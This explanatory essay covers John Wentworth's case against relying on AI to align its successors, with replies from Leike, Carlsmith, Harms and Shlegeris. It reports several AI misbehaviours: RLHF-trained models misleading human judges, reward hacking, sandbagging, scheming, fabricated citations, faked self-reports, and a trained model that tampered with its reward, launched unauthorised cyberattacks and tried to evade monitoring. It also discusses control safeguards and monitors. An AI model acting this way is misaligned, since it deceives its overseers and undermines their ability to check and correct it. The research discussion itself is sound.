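# John Wentworth on AI alignment: where trial and error fails, and why AI-written alignment research may be plausible but wrong

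## The plan to have AI align its successors

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check what it does. Companies already work on this problem for chatbots and coding agents. It is harder for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain, and nobody has a method for aligning such a system. Researchers also disagree about what would count as such a method and how dangerous a misaligned superintelligence would be, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute acknowledge in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

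Many people in the field hope to avoid solving the harder version of the problem themselves. Their plan, called bootstrapping, is to align a first AI just well enough to do alignment research, use the results to align a more capable successor, and repeat until some generation works out how to align superintelligence.

John Wentworth has criticised the plan for years. He is an independent researcher who publishes mostly on LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment field debates in public. His research is mathematical. In *Natural Latents* (2025), he and David Lorell worked out when one mind can be sure of finding its own concepts in another mind that makes the same predictions. His case against the plan rests on three posts that contain almost no mathematics. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (August 2022) is about problems that trial and error cannot find. *Why Not Just Outsource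 Alignment Research To An AI?* (March 2023) is about clients who cannot judge the expert they hire. *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025) is about AI-written research that looks right but is wrong.

### How developers train a model

The plan starts from training methods that companies already use. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, much of it from the internet. Developers then shape its behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

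In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the scores come from human judgement. Raters read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. No company can pay people to read every answer a model produces during training, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the raters' choices. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and developers tune it so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

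1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88 percent chance. Training against the reward model then shifts the language model towards answers with a high r, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

The number r measures what raters think of an answer, so it tracks the truth only as far as their judgments do. For that reason, *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* (2023), an explainer on LessWrong, doubts that RLHF would carry over to superintelligence, whose output people probably could not follow. It also doubts that recursive reward modelling, a proposed extension that uses AI models to help people judge answers, would scale indefinitely.

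Some tasks don't need a human rater, because a program can check whether code passes its tests or whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one. Developers can then train a model directly on the result. Automatic checks are inexpensive, and a model can't raise its score through flattery. But it can score well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it may find a way to pass the tests without writing code that works. Training on human ratings can encourage sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear.

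### The plan, step by step

The plan in its current form goes back to Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team. *A minimal viable product for alignment* (Leike, 2022) takes its title from a start-up term for the crudest version of a product that still does its job. Leike argued that a once-and-for-all solution to alignment may exist but lie outside the small set of problems that people can solve. He therefore proposed a nearer target, an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI.

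From there the plan runs roughly as follows.

1. People align a first AI with the methods they have, such as RLHF and recursive reward modelling. They also check that it is not scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend.
2. The AI does alignment research. It writes code, runs experiments, designs tests and suggests new methods, and people judge the results.
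3. Developers use the methods that pass to align a more capable AI, which takes over more of the research.
4. The cycle repeats. People move from doing the work to supervising it, and in the end one generation produces a method good enough for superintelligence.

Leike thought the first step was manageable for several reasons. The first AI would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it would work faster than they do and could try many more things at once. It would not need access to the open internet. It would not have to share all its knowledge, as long as it sometimes produced something helpful. People would not need fundamentally new ideas of their own, since judging an idea is often easier than having one. Leike asked readers to imagine the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future model, and then the best of a million.

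Leike acknowledges that the plan depends on someone picking the best proposals. If people can recognise a good one, perhaps with help from AI they trust, existing methods might be enough to train the first system. Otherwise, proposals from human researchers face the same problem, because nobody could recognise the good ones among those either. Leike also concedes that an AI that speeds up alignment work may speed up other machine-learning work more, because the day-to-day tasks are so similar. He answers that AI will probably be automating machine-learning research by then anyway, in which case the project would change the overall pace very little.

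The plan seems circular, because people need an aligned AI to find out how to align AI. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* compares this to starting a car engine. The pistons have to be moving before the fuel can burn, so a small electric motor turns them first. RLHF would be the starter motor. The comparison holds only if aligning the AI researcher is easier than aligning superintelligence. If the two are equally hard, the plan replaces one hard problem with another and leaves people with two systems to align.

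The attraction is speed. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, with four years to build a trustworthy AI researcher of human level and then use it on the rest of the problem. On the podcast episode AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike spoke of automated researchers doing "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* works out what that would take. If AI does a fraction p of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

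1 / (1 − p).

Automating 90 percent of the work makes research ten times as fast, and automating 99 percent makes it a hundred times as fast. Doing a thousand years of work in a week means going 52,000 times as fast, so people can do only about one part in 52,000 of the original labour. The explainer gives a less extreme example, in which a paper takes 100 hours to write by hand and one hour to read and assess. If AI does all the writing and people still do all the reading, research speeds up about a hundredfold. Nearly all the remaining human time then goes to assessing papers, so research can get much faster only if people read less.

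OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, but the idea had already spread. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) calls automated safety research the main plan of many AI companies. AI agents already do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, including sycophancy and deception, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

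### Carlsmith's version

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest statement of the plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He defines Leike's phrase "alignment MVP" more precisely, as AI that safely performs all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Such an AI could work under human supervision well before what Carlsmith calls "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play any meaningful part in keeping the research safe or sound.

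Carlsmith compares this route with one on which people align superintelligence unaided. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research safely, so it would count as an alignment MVP. Building an alignment MVP therefore cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence alone, they could also build the MVP. The reverse does not follow, because people might be able to build an alignment MVP but need its help to align superintelligence.

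This argument shows only that the first step is no harder than the whole problem, but the plan needs it to be easier. Some people think that safely automating research at the level of top experts already involves nearly all the difficulty of aligning superintelligence. Carlsmith doubts this because he expects superintelligence to bring distinctive challenges.

He argues for trying anyway, largely because safety will fall behind if AI takes over the work of making AI more capable while safety work still depends on people, who are few and slow. He would begin with experimental alignment research, where results can be tested, and use large amounts of it to find better ways of judging the more philosophical kind, where people mostly have to think and argue. He believes there is "a real shot" at making this work, but he also finds failure worryingly plausible.

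### Three ways to fail

Carlsmith lists many things that could go wrong, including a simple shortage of staff and computing power. Most of them end in sabotage, a failure that people recognise, or a wrong solution that people believe.

Sabotage requires a scheming AI, which might plant flaws in the research or do worse work than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. AI control is a branch of safety research that develops safeguards meant to work even when the AI tries to get around them.

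The plan can also fail in more mundane ways that the company would recognise. The AI may not be good enough, or time may run out. Readers may have no idea what to make of the AI's output, which Carlsmith calls cluelessness. Even unlimited research at the level of top human experts may not be enough. A company in any of these positions at least knows that it has no method and should not build the next system. It might still build it, and Carlsmith worries about how much restraint the world can manage.

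Wentworth is concerned that an AI could produce alignment research that looks right but is wrong, and that the company's researchers could check it as well as they can, approve it, and rely on it to build a stronger system. This could happen without sabotage or any intent to deceive. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* he calls such output "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong or worthless. He expects scheming to be either unlikely or comparatively easy to fix in what he calls early transformative AI, systems of roughly human level that can greatly speed up research. Bowkis and colleagues have since raised a similar worry about research agents that are not scheming.

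The categories overlap somewhat, since undetected sabotage also leaves people believing something false. They are still worth keeping apart, because a company could prove that its AI was not scheming and still have learned very little about whether the AI's research was correct.

Having each AI align its successor adds another difficulty. Suppose people and a first AI test a safety method on that AI, find no fault with it, and apply it to a successor that can do something the first AI could not, such as reliably tell when it is being tested. The successor may then fail in a way that no experiment on the first AI could have revealed. The *bootstrapping blind spot* is the possibility that one generation of AI, and the people using it, miss failures that appear only in its successor. The phrase is not Wentworth's, but he raises a similar worry in the January 2025 post. He says there that the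 earliest useful AI must not only refrain from killing anyone but also start a chain in which each generation gets the next to solve its share of the problem, up to superintelligence.

Carlsmith expects the first step to be easier because superintelligence will bring challenges that weaker systems do not. But researchers cannot study those challenges directly in a weaker system.

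## When trial and error cannot find the problem

Engineers usually get a design right by trying it, seeing what goes wrong, fixing the problem and trying again. Wentworth calls this the iterative design loop. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, he argues that people who worry about extinction should plan mainly for cases where the loop fails.

1. If the loop works for alignment, people see the problems in time and can fix them, or at least avoid making them worse. Humanity then probably survives.
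2. So if AI kills everyone, the loop has probably failed for one reason or another.
3. So people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should mostly work on cases in which the loop fails.

The second step also assumes that the loop's chance of failing is not very small. Suppose, for illustration, that the loop has a 60 percent chance of working, and that the risk of extinction is 5 percent if it works and 50 percent if it fails. Success then contributes 3 percentage points of risk and failure contributes 20, so about 87 percent of the total risk comes from cases where the loop fails.

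An early commenter on LessWrong objected to the third step, arguing that a problem can hold most of the danger and still be a poor use of effort because nobody can make progress on it. In the illustration, research that removed a third of the 3 points would do more good than research that removed a fiftieth of the 20. The commenter added that technical fields mostly advance through iteration, so people should expect less from methods that do without it, and that researchers can sometimes restate a problem that looks impossible to iterate on as one they can test. Wentworth agreed with that last point. He replied that making hidden problems visible enough to iterate on is one of the main lines of attack, and that this is why he values interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

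Wentworth names two causes of failure that most of his readers already knew. AI capabilities might jump suddenly, in which case the first system to make the jump has to be right the first time. Or an AI might behave well to deceive its developers, who would then learn nothing from watching it. He considers these causes among the most obviously dangerous but not among the most robust. Most of the post is about simpler causes that require neither a sudden jump nor a deceptive AI.

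Even if a sudden jump is possible, researchers can learn from experiments and failures before it happens. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, holds this view, although he agrees that people may have to get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters. Researchers can, for instance, build small models of the failures they fear and practise on those. But nothing forces a company to solve alignment before it builds a dangerous system, and Christiano thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions without making the science much harder.

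### Faults that training hides

In Wentworth's simplest example, which doesn't involve AI, a software executive worried about errors starts paying developers a bonus for changes that lower the number of error messages on a dashboard, and fines them for changes that raise it. Before long the developers stop writing code that reports errors, and the software fails silently. They may fix some real problems early on, but the rest go unfixed because nobody sees them.

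In an invented example, a program has 100 faults, and 70 of them show up on the dashboard. Once the bonuses start, the developers fix 40 of the visible faults and hide another 20.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visible faults | 70 | 10 |
| Hidden faults | 30 | 50 |
| All faults | 100 | 60 |

The program has improved, but by much less than the executive thinks. The dashboard count is down 86 percent, while the true count is down only 40 percent, and five out of six remaining faults are now hidden. The executive also cannot tell how many faults the developers hid. If they had fixed all 60 faults that disappeared from the dashboard, it would still show 10, but the program would have 40 faults left instead of 60. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in AI training, where a low score on a cheating monitor can come from a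 run with little cheating or from one that is almost entirely cheating.

Wentworth thinks RLHF works like the executive's bonus scheme. Human raters consistently overlook certain kinds of mistake, and training on their ratings favours those mistakes. This selection effect occurs even if the model is not very capable and has no intent to deceive. He calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because it is the only one he knows of that makes problems less visible. He thinks one of the most likely failures is that a company notices some problems and trains the model until nobody can see them, without fixing their causes.

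Wentworth raises the objection that organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, yet humanity is still here. He replies that organisations do hide problems, which are sometimes discovered only after a disaster, but that twentieth-century technology made it hard for any such disaster to kill everyone.

Another commenter objected that the argument treats the loop as either working or failing, when it can work to varying degrees. If the program in the invented example only had to get below 70 faults to be safe, the bonus scheme would have been good enough, even with the hidden faults. RLHF likewise fixes some problems and hides others, and it might be enough if alignment is not too hard.

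Wentworth replied that research on RLHF is very unlikely to determine whether alignment gets solved. He argued that if iteration can solve alignment, customer complaints, bug reports and product testing will push companies to solve it anyway. If iteration can't, a little more of it won't help. When the commenter pressed him, he put the chance that iteration fails to align human-level AI close to 1. The commenter answered that someone so pessimistic should focus on the few cases where the outcome is close, because effort could still change it. Wentworth distrusts any advice to do slightly more of what everyone already does.

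Much of the case depends on that estimate of nearly 1. The examples in the post cannot establish it, because they show several ways trial and error can fail but not how often it does.

### Does RLHF hide errors in practice?

In the best-known test, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models that are now several generations old. Some models chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for their choice, and another wrote programs. People then judged output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each argument, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests.

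After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but the judges approved more of their output, including more of the wrong output.

| | Wrong output accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges who checked programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after RLHF, so they had not become lazier. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also wrote tangled code that passed the judges' own tests but failed harder ones. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, wrong output misled people far less often. They also tried a type of detector that had spotted deliberately planted misbehaviour almost perfectly, but here it did little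 better than guessing.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) describe a serious flaw in the reading experiment. During training, the code cut the passages so short that the language model could not have worked out the answer in almost nine cases out of ten. The reward model was never given the passage, so training could reward an argument for being persuasive but not for being true. Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the whole passage. This time RLHF raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent.

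Chandna and colleagues' result has gaps too, because they reran only one of the three set-ups and did no human study. When they cut the passages short again but kept their other changes, accuracy fell back towards chance, but they still did not see the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain that pattern. They also doubt that similar but milder cuts explain most of the effect in the programming experiment. The original team said, in a reply that Chandna and colleagues published alongside their online critique, that it had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose to imitate raters with no time to check a long text.

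The two studies are compatible. RLHF rewarded persuasion when the scorer could not see the evidence and improved accuracy when the scorer could. So the damage seems to depend on how well someone can check the work, whereas Wentworth treats it as a property of RLHF itself. His worry is still reasonable for work that raters cannot check well. Chandna and colleagues accept this worry in general and say training on feedback from ordinary users has already led production systems to mislead people.

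In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to openly available models. He compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to act as assistants. The rate of made-up citations was 4.8 percent for the base models and 56.7 percent for the assistants. Reward hacking could explain the difference, because a rater who does not look up a reference will find a fake one as impressive as a real one. Naboulsi calls this explanation "possibly, but not proven", since the assistants may simply be more willing to follow an instruction to give sources. Testing it would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether the rate of fake citations changes too. People have also noticed the fake citations, which are less common in newer models, so trial and error is making some progress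 on this problem.

Other kinds of training besides RLHF also have this problem. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) describes a large model that Anthropic researchers trained in 80 environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. But on many of Anthropic's standard alignment tests, it looked as well aligned as it had at the start of training, according to a passage Naboulsi quotes. The word "uniquely" therefore looks too strong. The researchers did find the misbehaviour, but they had chosen the environments and knew what to look for.

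Developers can also improve the conditions for iteration. They can set some tests aside, never train against them, and stop if a model fails one. They can also examine a model more closely with each round of correction. Statisticians take a similar precaution when they run many tests at once. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, twenty tests produce one false alarm on average, so statisticians demand stronger evidence from each. Whether iteration works therefore depends partly on what developers choose to do. Improving its chances may be easier than solving alignment without it, since scientists have hardly ever solved a major problem without experiments. This objection is hard to answer for faults that people know to test for, but Wentworth's next examples are about faults that nobody has thought of.

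### Asking an AI for warnings

Someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The design works as promised, the plans spread online, and the world has clean power. But the generator is also easy to turn into a bomb. The model would have told the user this if asked, but the user never thought to ask, and nothing went wrong in testing to prompt the question.

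Wentworth uses a story to argue against an obvious remedy, training the AI to suggest the questions. In the story, a medieval lord has an enemy who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord watches the enemy dig a hole, stretch a cloth over it, pile dung on top and run water through. The enemy then adds coal and brimstone to what has collected in the hole. This looks no more dangerous to the lord than a shaman's ceremony.

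Suppose that one AI warns him that the powder will explode, while another tells him that the ceremony lets the enemy see from afar. He doesn't know enough chemistry to tell which is right, and hearing them debate wouldn't teach him enough. He could make some powder to find out, but then he would be mixing explosives in his backyard, following a procedure he doesn't understand on the advice of an AI that may not be friendly.

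An AI that volunteered warnings would have solved the problem in the fusion case, because the model would have given the right answer if asked. It would not solve the lord's problem, because he receives a true warning and cannot tell it from a false one. A warning is useful only if people can check it or already have good reason to trust the AI, and a company that is using AI to find out how to align AI cannot assume it has that reason. Wentworth also told a reader that the loop has to be able to recover from mistakes, and that acting on malicious advice even once could end it permanently.

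The gunpowder story is weaker than it looks, though, because the lord could light a pinch of the powder at a safe distance to learn which AI to believe. He has a way to check, even if it is expensive and somewhat dangerous. The story fits better where a danger appears only at full scale, or only in a system too powerful to test safely.

### Slow feedback and experts nobody can judge

Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would not have revealed its harm. The test would have had to run for decades across a whole population, as the petrol's actual use more or less did. Wentworth expects readers to object that anything capable of wiping out humanity would be easier to notice. He replies that the final cause might be obvious while the conditions that made it possible built up slowly. Lead made people more aggressive and less intelligent, and something else could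 do the same on a larger scale. He offers this as a possibility, without calling it likely. One reader pointed out that the makers of leaded petrol knew it was harmful and sold it for profit, and suggested the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer as a better example of a surprise.

People who suspect that they are asking the wrong questions can consult experts, but then they have to choose the experts. Wentworth's example is someone who knows little about software and so cannot tell a good software engineer from a bad one. A commenter once asked him why such a person could not just check whether the code works, but knowing what to check takes some expertise. Experts tend to forget this outside their own field, much as a physicist may find a newspaper's physics coverage absurd and then believe its foreign news. A client who cannot see that an expert is bad has no reason to look for a better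 one, so trial and error fails here too. Wentworth says that some general tricks help, but only to a limited extent.

### Goals that nobody can measure

Wentworth takes the last cause, which he considers the most fundamental, from Christiano. Trial and error can show someone how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob decide whether he *should*, because a successful manipulation and a good decision can look identical from outside. Christiano gives other pairs of goals like this, such as reducing reported crime and reducing actual crime. He expects a society that pursues the measurable goal in each pair to do well for a while, as people notice where it differs from the real goal and correct for the difference. Later, he expects these corrections to become too complicated for human reasoning, and people to gradually lose their influence over society's direction.

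Wentworth adds that engineers in most fields know roughly what they want, but in alignment, finding out what people want is a central part of the problem. The commenter who had questioned him about his estimate found it odd that he relied on Christiano here, because Christiano thinks the effect is much less severe than Wentworth does.

Max Harms, another alignment researcher, addresses the whole list in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (October 2025). He asks whether careful people could use trial and error to build a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction and lets its developers shut it down. He imagines a system about as capable as a thousand fast and brilliant people. It thinks in readable text and has learned to behave corrigibly in situations like those it trained on. Interpretability researchers study it, security staff try to break its containment, and one wise and cautious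 person is in charge. Harms thinks the attempt would be reckless and would probably fail. He disagrees with Wentworth only about whether anyone can know in advance that it would fail.

For a rough figure, Harms groups the causes of failure into three and gives each a chance of ending in disaster. He puts sudden capability gains at 25 percent, deception and hidden problems at 50 percent, and confusion about the goal at 70 percent. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is

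0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 percent. Harms presents this as thinking out loud, and the result depends heavily on independence. With the same three numbers, the chance of success could be as high as 30 percent if the failures tend to occur together, and it could be zero if they rarely do.

Harms is hopeful partly because an AI that was even roughly corrigible would search its own mind for schemes and flaws and report them. Wentworth replied that training can only select for reports that *look like* they came from such a search. Faking the search may be easier than doing it, and people find it very hard to tell the difference. Today's models already settle on an answer and then make up an account of how they reached it.

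Harms countered with the example of a student learning algebra. A teacher cannot see understanding directly, but can set harder problems, leave the room, ask for an essay on the principles and watch for cheating. Each test the student passes is some evidence of understanding. Tests should likewise give evidence of an AI's motives, at least if researchers can sometimes make it believe that nobody is watching.

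Wentworth rejects this way of reasoning in general. He argues that when people use something easy to measure as evidence about something hard to measure, they are usually so wrong about how the two are related that they would do better to ignore the measurement. In *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*, he himself recommends measuring many different things, because experimenters rarely know in advance which confounding factors matter. That advice seems to leave more room for Harms's varied tests than Wentworth allows in his reply.

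Harms also asked whether many other fields have problems this nasty and make progress anyway. Wentworth's answer was mostly no. He thinks the fields that make progress have some way around the difficulty, such as enough customers who can recognise a bad product, and that the others mostly stand still or fake their progress.

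## Why AI-written alignment research may look right and be wrong

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth compares a company that asks an AI to do its alignment research to a client who hires an expert in a subject the client does not understand. The essay opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some drawn in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

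Wentworth thinks the sketch is too optimistic, because the client in it has at least found a real expert. Developers choose their expert through training and prompting, so they are in the same position as the client who cannot tell a good software engineer from a bad one. If raters cannot tell expert writing about alignment from inexpert writing, they cannot reliably reward the expert writing.

The client may also misread the answer. In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model predicts what text would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague with interpretability tools correctly reports that the model is not trying to deceive anyone, and their boss decides to trust the answer. Neither the colleague nor the boss notices that the answer is not a judgement about the plan. The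 example fits the text predictors of its time better than today's assistants, and Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler.

Trial and error cannot fix mistakes that the client never notices. Better software design would prevent some of them. Wentworth describes an aircraft whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, because its lever sat next to an identical one for the flaps. A small rubber wheel on the gear lever solved the problem. But the designer of such a fix has to know which mistake to prevent, and in alignment that again takes an expert.

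He advises that people who hope to hand the problem to AI become experts themselves. They should study how to align AI much smarter than humans, not just the tricks that work on current models. He doubts anyone will master this soon, since no such system exists to learn from, but he expects even partial understanding to help.

Some readers replied with Leike's argument that people who cannot recognise a good answer could not solve alignment by themselves either. Wentworth agreed that this is true at any given moment, but said people can learn. One reader who favours automation said people should do alignment research now partly so that they can automate it better later, which puts the two sides closer on this point than the post's title suggests.

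### From a useful AI to a false solution

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth describes how the client's mistake could end in catastrophe. He simplifies the future to two stages, early transformative AI and then superintelligence. He assumes superintelligence will probably kill or permanently disempower everyone unless people solve some hard technical problems first.

1. A company builds early transformative AI and finds that it greatly speeds up research, including alignment research.
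2. The company's alignment team uses it to work on aligning superintelligence.
3. The AI produces slop. The team cannot safely test the proposal on a real superintelligence, and its members have only ever worked on aligning much weaker systems.
4. The team believes it has solved the problem.
5. The company applies the false solution and has the AI improve itself. By the time anyone notices the mistake, if anyone does, it is too late.

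Wentworth calls this the median path to disaster. He says he extrapolated it from how the major AI companies behave, and he gives no calculation. He accepts that early AI might have a 2 to 20 percent chance of scheming successfully, a range he hears from other researchers, but he thinks most of the danger comes later.

Several variants end the same way. The AI may be sycophantic and supply clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will work. Someone may ask it to attack its own proposal or prove it sound, but an argument that satisfies these particular researchers is much easier to find than a real solution, so the AI is likely to find the argument first. Or someone may examine the AI and correctly conclude that it is not scheming, but its answer may still be wrong.

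In other variants the company never asks its alignment team for help, wants the team only for appearances, or implements a simplified version of the team's solution. A commenter objected that these are failures of leadership, which no technical research can fix. Wentworth replied that deep technical understanding makes it easier for organisations to behave well. In a mature field such as electrical engineering, executives can use established knowledge, officials can base rules on it, and mediocre researchers can work without fooling themselves. The commenter was not persuaded, and a company that never consults its alignment team does seem to lack something other than technical knowledge.

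### How training selects for slop

One reader asked why an AI that was publishing elegant solutions to old puzzles in physics and biology would produce slop in alignment research. Wentworth expects both to happen at once. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers where a reliable test exists, but where people have to judge, it favours answers that suit their predictable biases, as he had already argued about RLHF.

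An invented example shows how this could mislead a company even as its AI improves. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 proposals and reviewers approve 90 percent of the right ones. Training on the reviewers' approval doubles the number of right proposals but also makes the wrong ones more convincing.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals | 10 | 20 |
| Right proposals approved | 9 | 18 |
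| Wrong proposals | 990 | 980 |
| Wrong proposals approved | 50 (5%) | 196 (20%) |
| Share of approved proposals that are right | 15% | 8% |

The AI is now twice as good at alignment research, but an approved proposal is only about half as likely to be right as before. If the wrong proposals had not become more convincing, the share of approved proposals that are right would have risen to 27 percent. So the outcome depends on whether training improves the AI's research faster than it makes its wrong proposals more convincing.

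Wentworth qualifies his forecast with his best guess that strong AI will need another advance as large as the transformer, the design behind current language models. If he is right, the behavior of today's models is a poor guide to how strong AI will behave, which weakens the forecast.

"Slop" describes the work and leaves open whether it came from scheming, reward hacking or an honest mistake.

In 2026 Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, made a similar distinction between an AI that does not try very hard to solve alignment, because it cares more about appearing to succeed, and one that tries but is not good enough. He suspects the second could be more dangerous. People can notice on easy tasks that an AI is not trying, which gives companies a reason to fix it. They could then be left with an AI that seems well aligned but whose wrong answers look right to people and to the AI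 itself. Asking such an AI to criticise its own work would not help much.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The usual reply to Wentworth, which Leike's plan relies on, is that people can check work they could not have produced. A reviewer of the 2023 post on LessWrong called this the main source of hope for outsourcing and complained that Wentworth had not dealt with it. The reviewer argued that if people could not check such work, someone who solved alignment could not convince others any better than someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer still worried that developers could train an AI to explain its answers clearly but could not easily test whether the training carried over to alignment research, and that a reckless company might follow its AI's reckless plan.

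Wentworth questioned the principle that checking is easier than producing in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (December 2022). He thinks the principle comes from a class of problems in computer science called NP, roughly those whose solutions are easy to check. Most experts believe that some of these problems are hard to solve, just as guessing a password is harder than testing one. But this supports the principle only for problems whose solutions are easy to check.

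His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops running. This is trivial, because a program that prints a word and ends will do. But no procedure can check, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

A commenter answered that a client can reject anything too hard to check. Someone who asks for a program that stops, and gets one whose behaviour is unclear, can ask for a simpler one. The commenter added that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it. Wentworth replied that reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review papers if a missed error meant a death sentence. The commenter responded that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either.

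They came closest to evidence when they discussed software security. Showing that a program has no weaknesses is very hard, but confirming a weakness is usually easy once someone has pointed it out. People could therefore have AI systems look for flaws in each other's work, then check the reported flaws themselves. Wentworth doubted that people would always recognise a real flaw, and noted that juries are unreliable even though they hear lawyers attack each other's arguments. He added that people would miss most of the flaws that are hard to recognise, so a lack of known examples proves little. The commenter proposed looking at cases where people eventually learn the truth, such as when someone uses a weakness to break into a system. In a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, the commenter had found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone explained them.

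That is evidence for using AI critics, but as another reader noted, confirming and fixing one flaw after another never shows that none remain. A company also cannot settle a dispute about superintelligence by building one and seeing what happens.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (June 2024), Wentworth guesses that most of his disagreement with Christiano is about how easy solutions are to check. He writes that if they were generally easy to check, delegation would work in general. One critic replied that what matters is whether checking a solution is easier than producing it. A refrigerator may have faults its buyer missed, but that is no reason to build one from scratch unless building it is easier than finding the faults. This is a good argument for delegating research but a weaker one for acting on the results, because checking research can be easier than producing it and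 still be too hard to do reliably.

Carlsmith is more hopeful because companies have a commercial reason to improve checking and to solve sycophancy and reward hacking, which also spoil business plans, product designs and research on making AI more capable. Until they are solved, these problems will slow dangerous progress too. People also already know how to judge research at the level of the best human experts.

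He sees limits to this comfort. People usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague is honestly trying, but they may have no such reason with an AI. Mistakes in other fields may matter less than mistakes in alignment, and little time may be left for alignment once companies have automated most of science. The more philosophical part of alignment research is also especially hard to judge. Joshua Clymer gives an example in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, as part of a worry he later disputes. In 2021 Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, disagreed about how suddenly AI would take off, and many readers could not tell who was right. An AI might likewise make reasonable points that nobody knows how to assess.

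A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought the gap might be permanent. Companies can ultimately measure progress in AI capabilities by revenue and can usually recover from a failed attempt, whereas in alignment they have to rely on human judgement and may not get to try again. Commercial pressure would then improve the checks that alignment shares with other fields, but not necessarily the ones alignment needs most.

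### Is scheming the bigger danger?

In the 2025 post, Wentworth argued against AI control, the research on safeguards against scheming. Buck Shlegeris, one of its main proponents, replied that the post was a reasonable account of the field's limits but did not convince him that control should get less than about 20 percent of safety research effort. He thinks that stopping early AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research is clearly worthwhile, and that sceptics have to show why scheming can be ignored. He counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, and favours work on getting it from an AI that is not scheming as a separate problem.

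Shlegeris said that he had never justified a numerical estimate of how much control matters, partly because doing so would require forecasting the development of powerful AI in detail. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found that they disagreed mainly about how likely scheming is in early transformative AI and how hard it would be to fix, but had never argued it out.

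Another commenter put made-up numbers into Wentworth's two-stage model. In the example, people have a 90 percent chance of surviving the early stage and a 1 percent chance of surviving the later one. An extra billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving whichever stage it is spent on.

| Extra spending | Early risk | Later risk | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 99% | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% |
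| AI control | 5% | 99% | 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95% |
| Alignment of superintelligence | 10% | 98% | 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% |

The commenter concluded that alignment and control research are both worth billions, and that the model is therefore not an argument against control research. But spending on alignment adds 0.9 percentage points, 18 times as much as the 0.05 added by spending on control. If money or researchers are scarce, these numbers support Wentworth's priorities.

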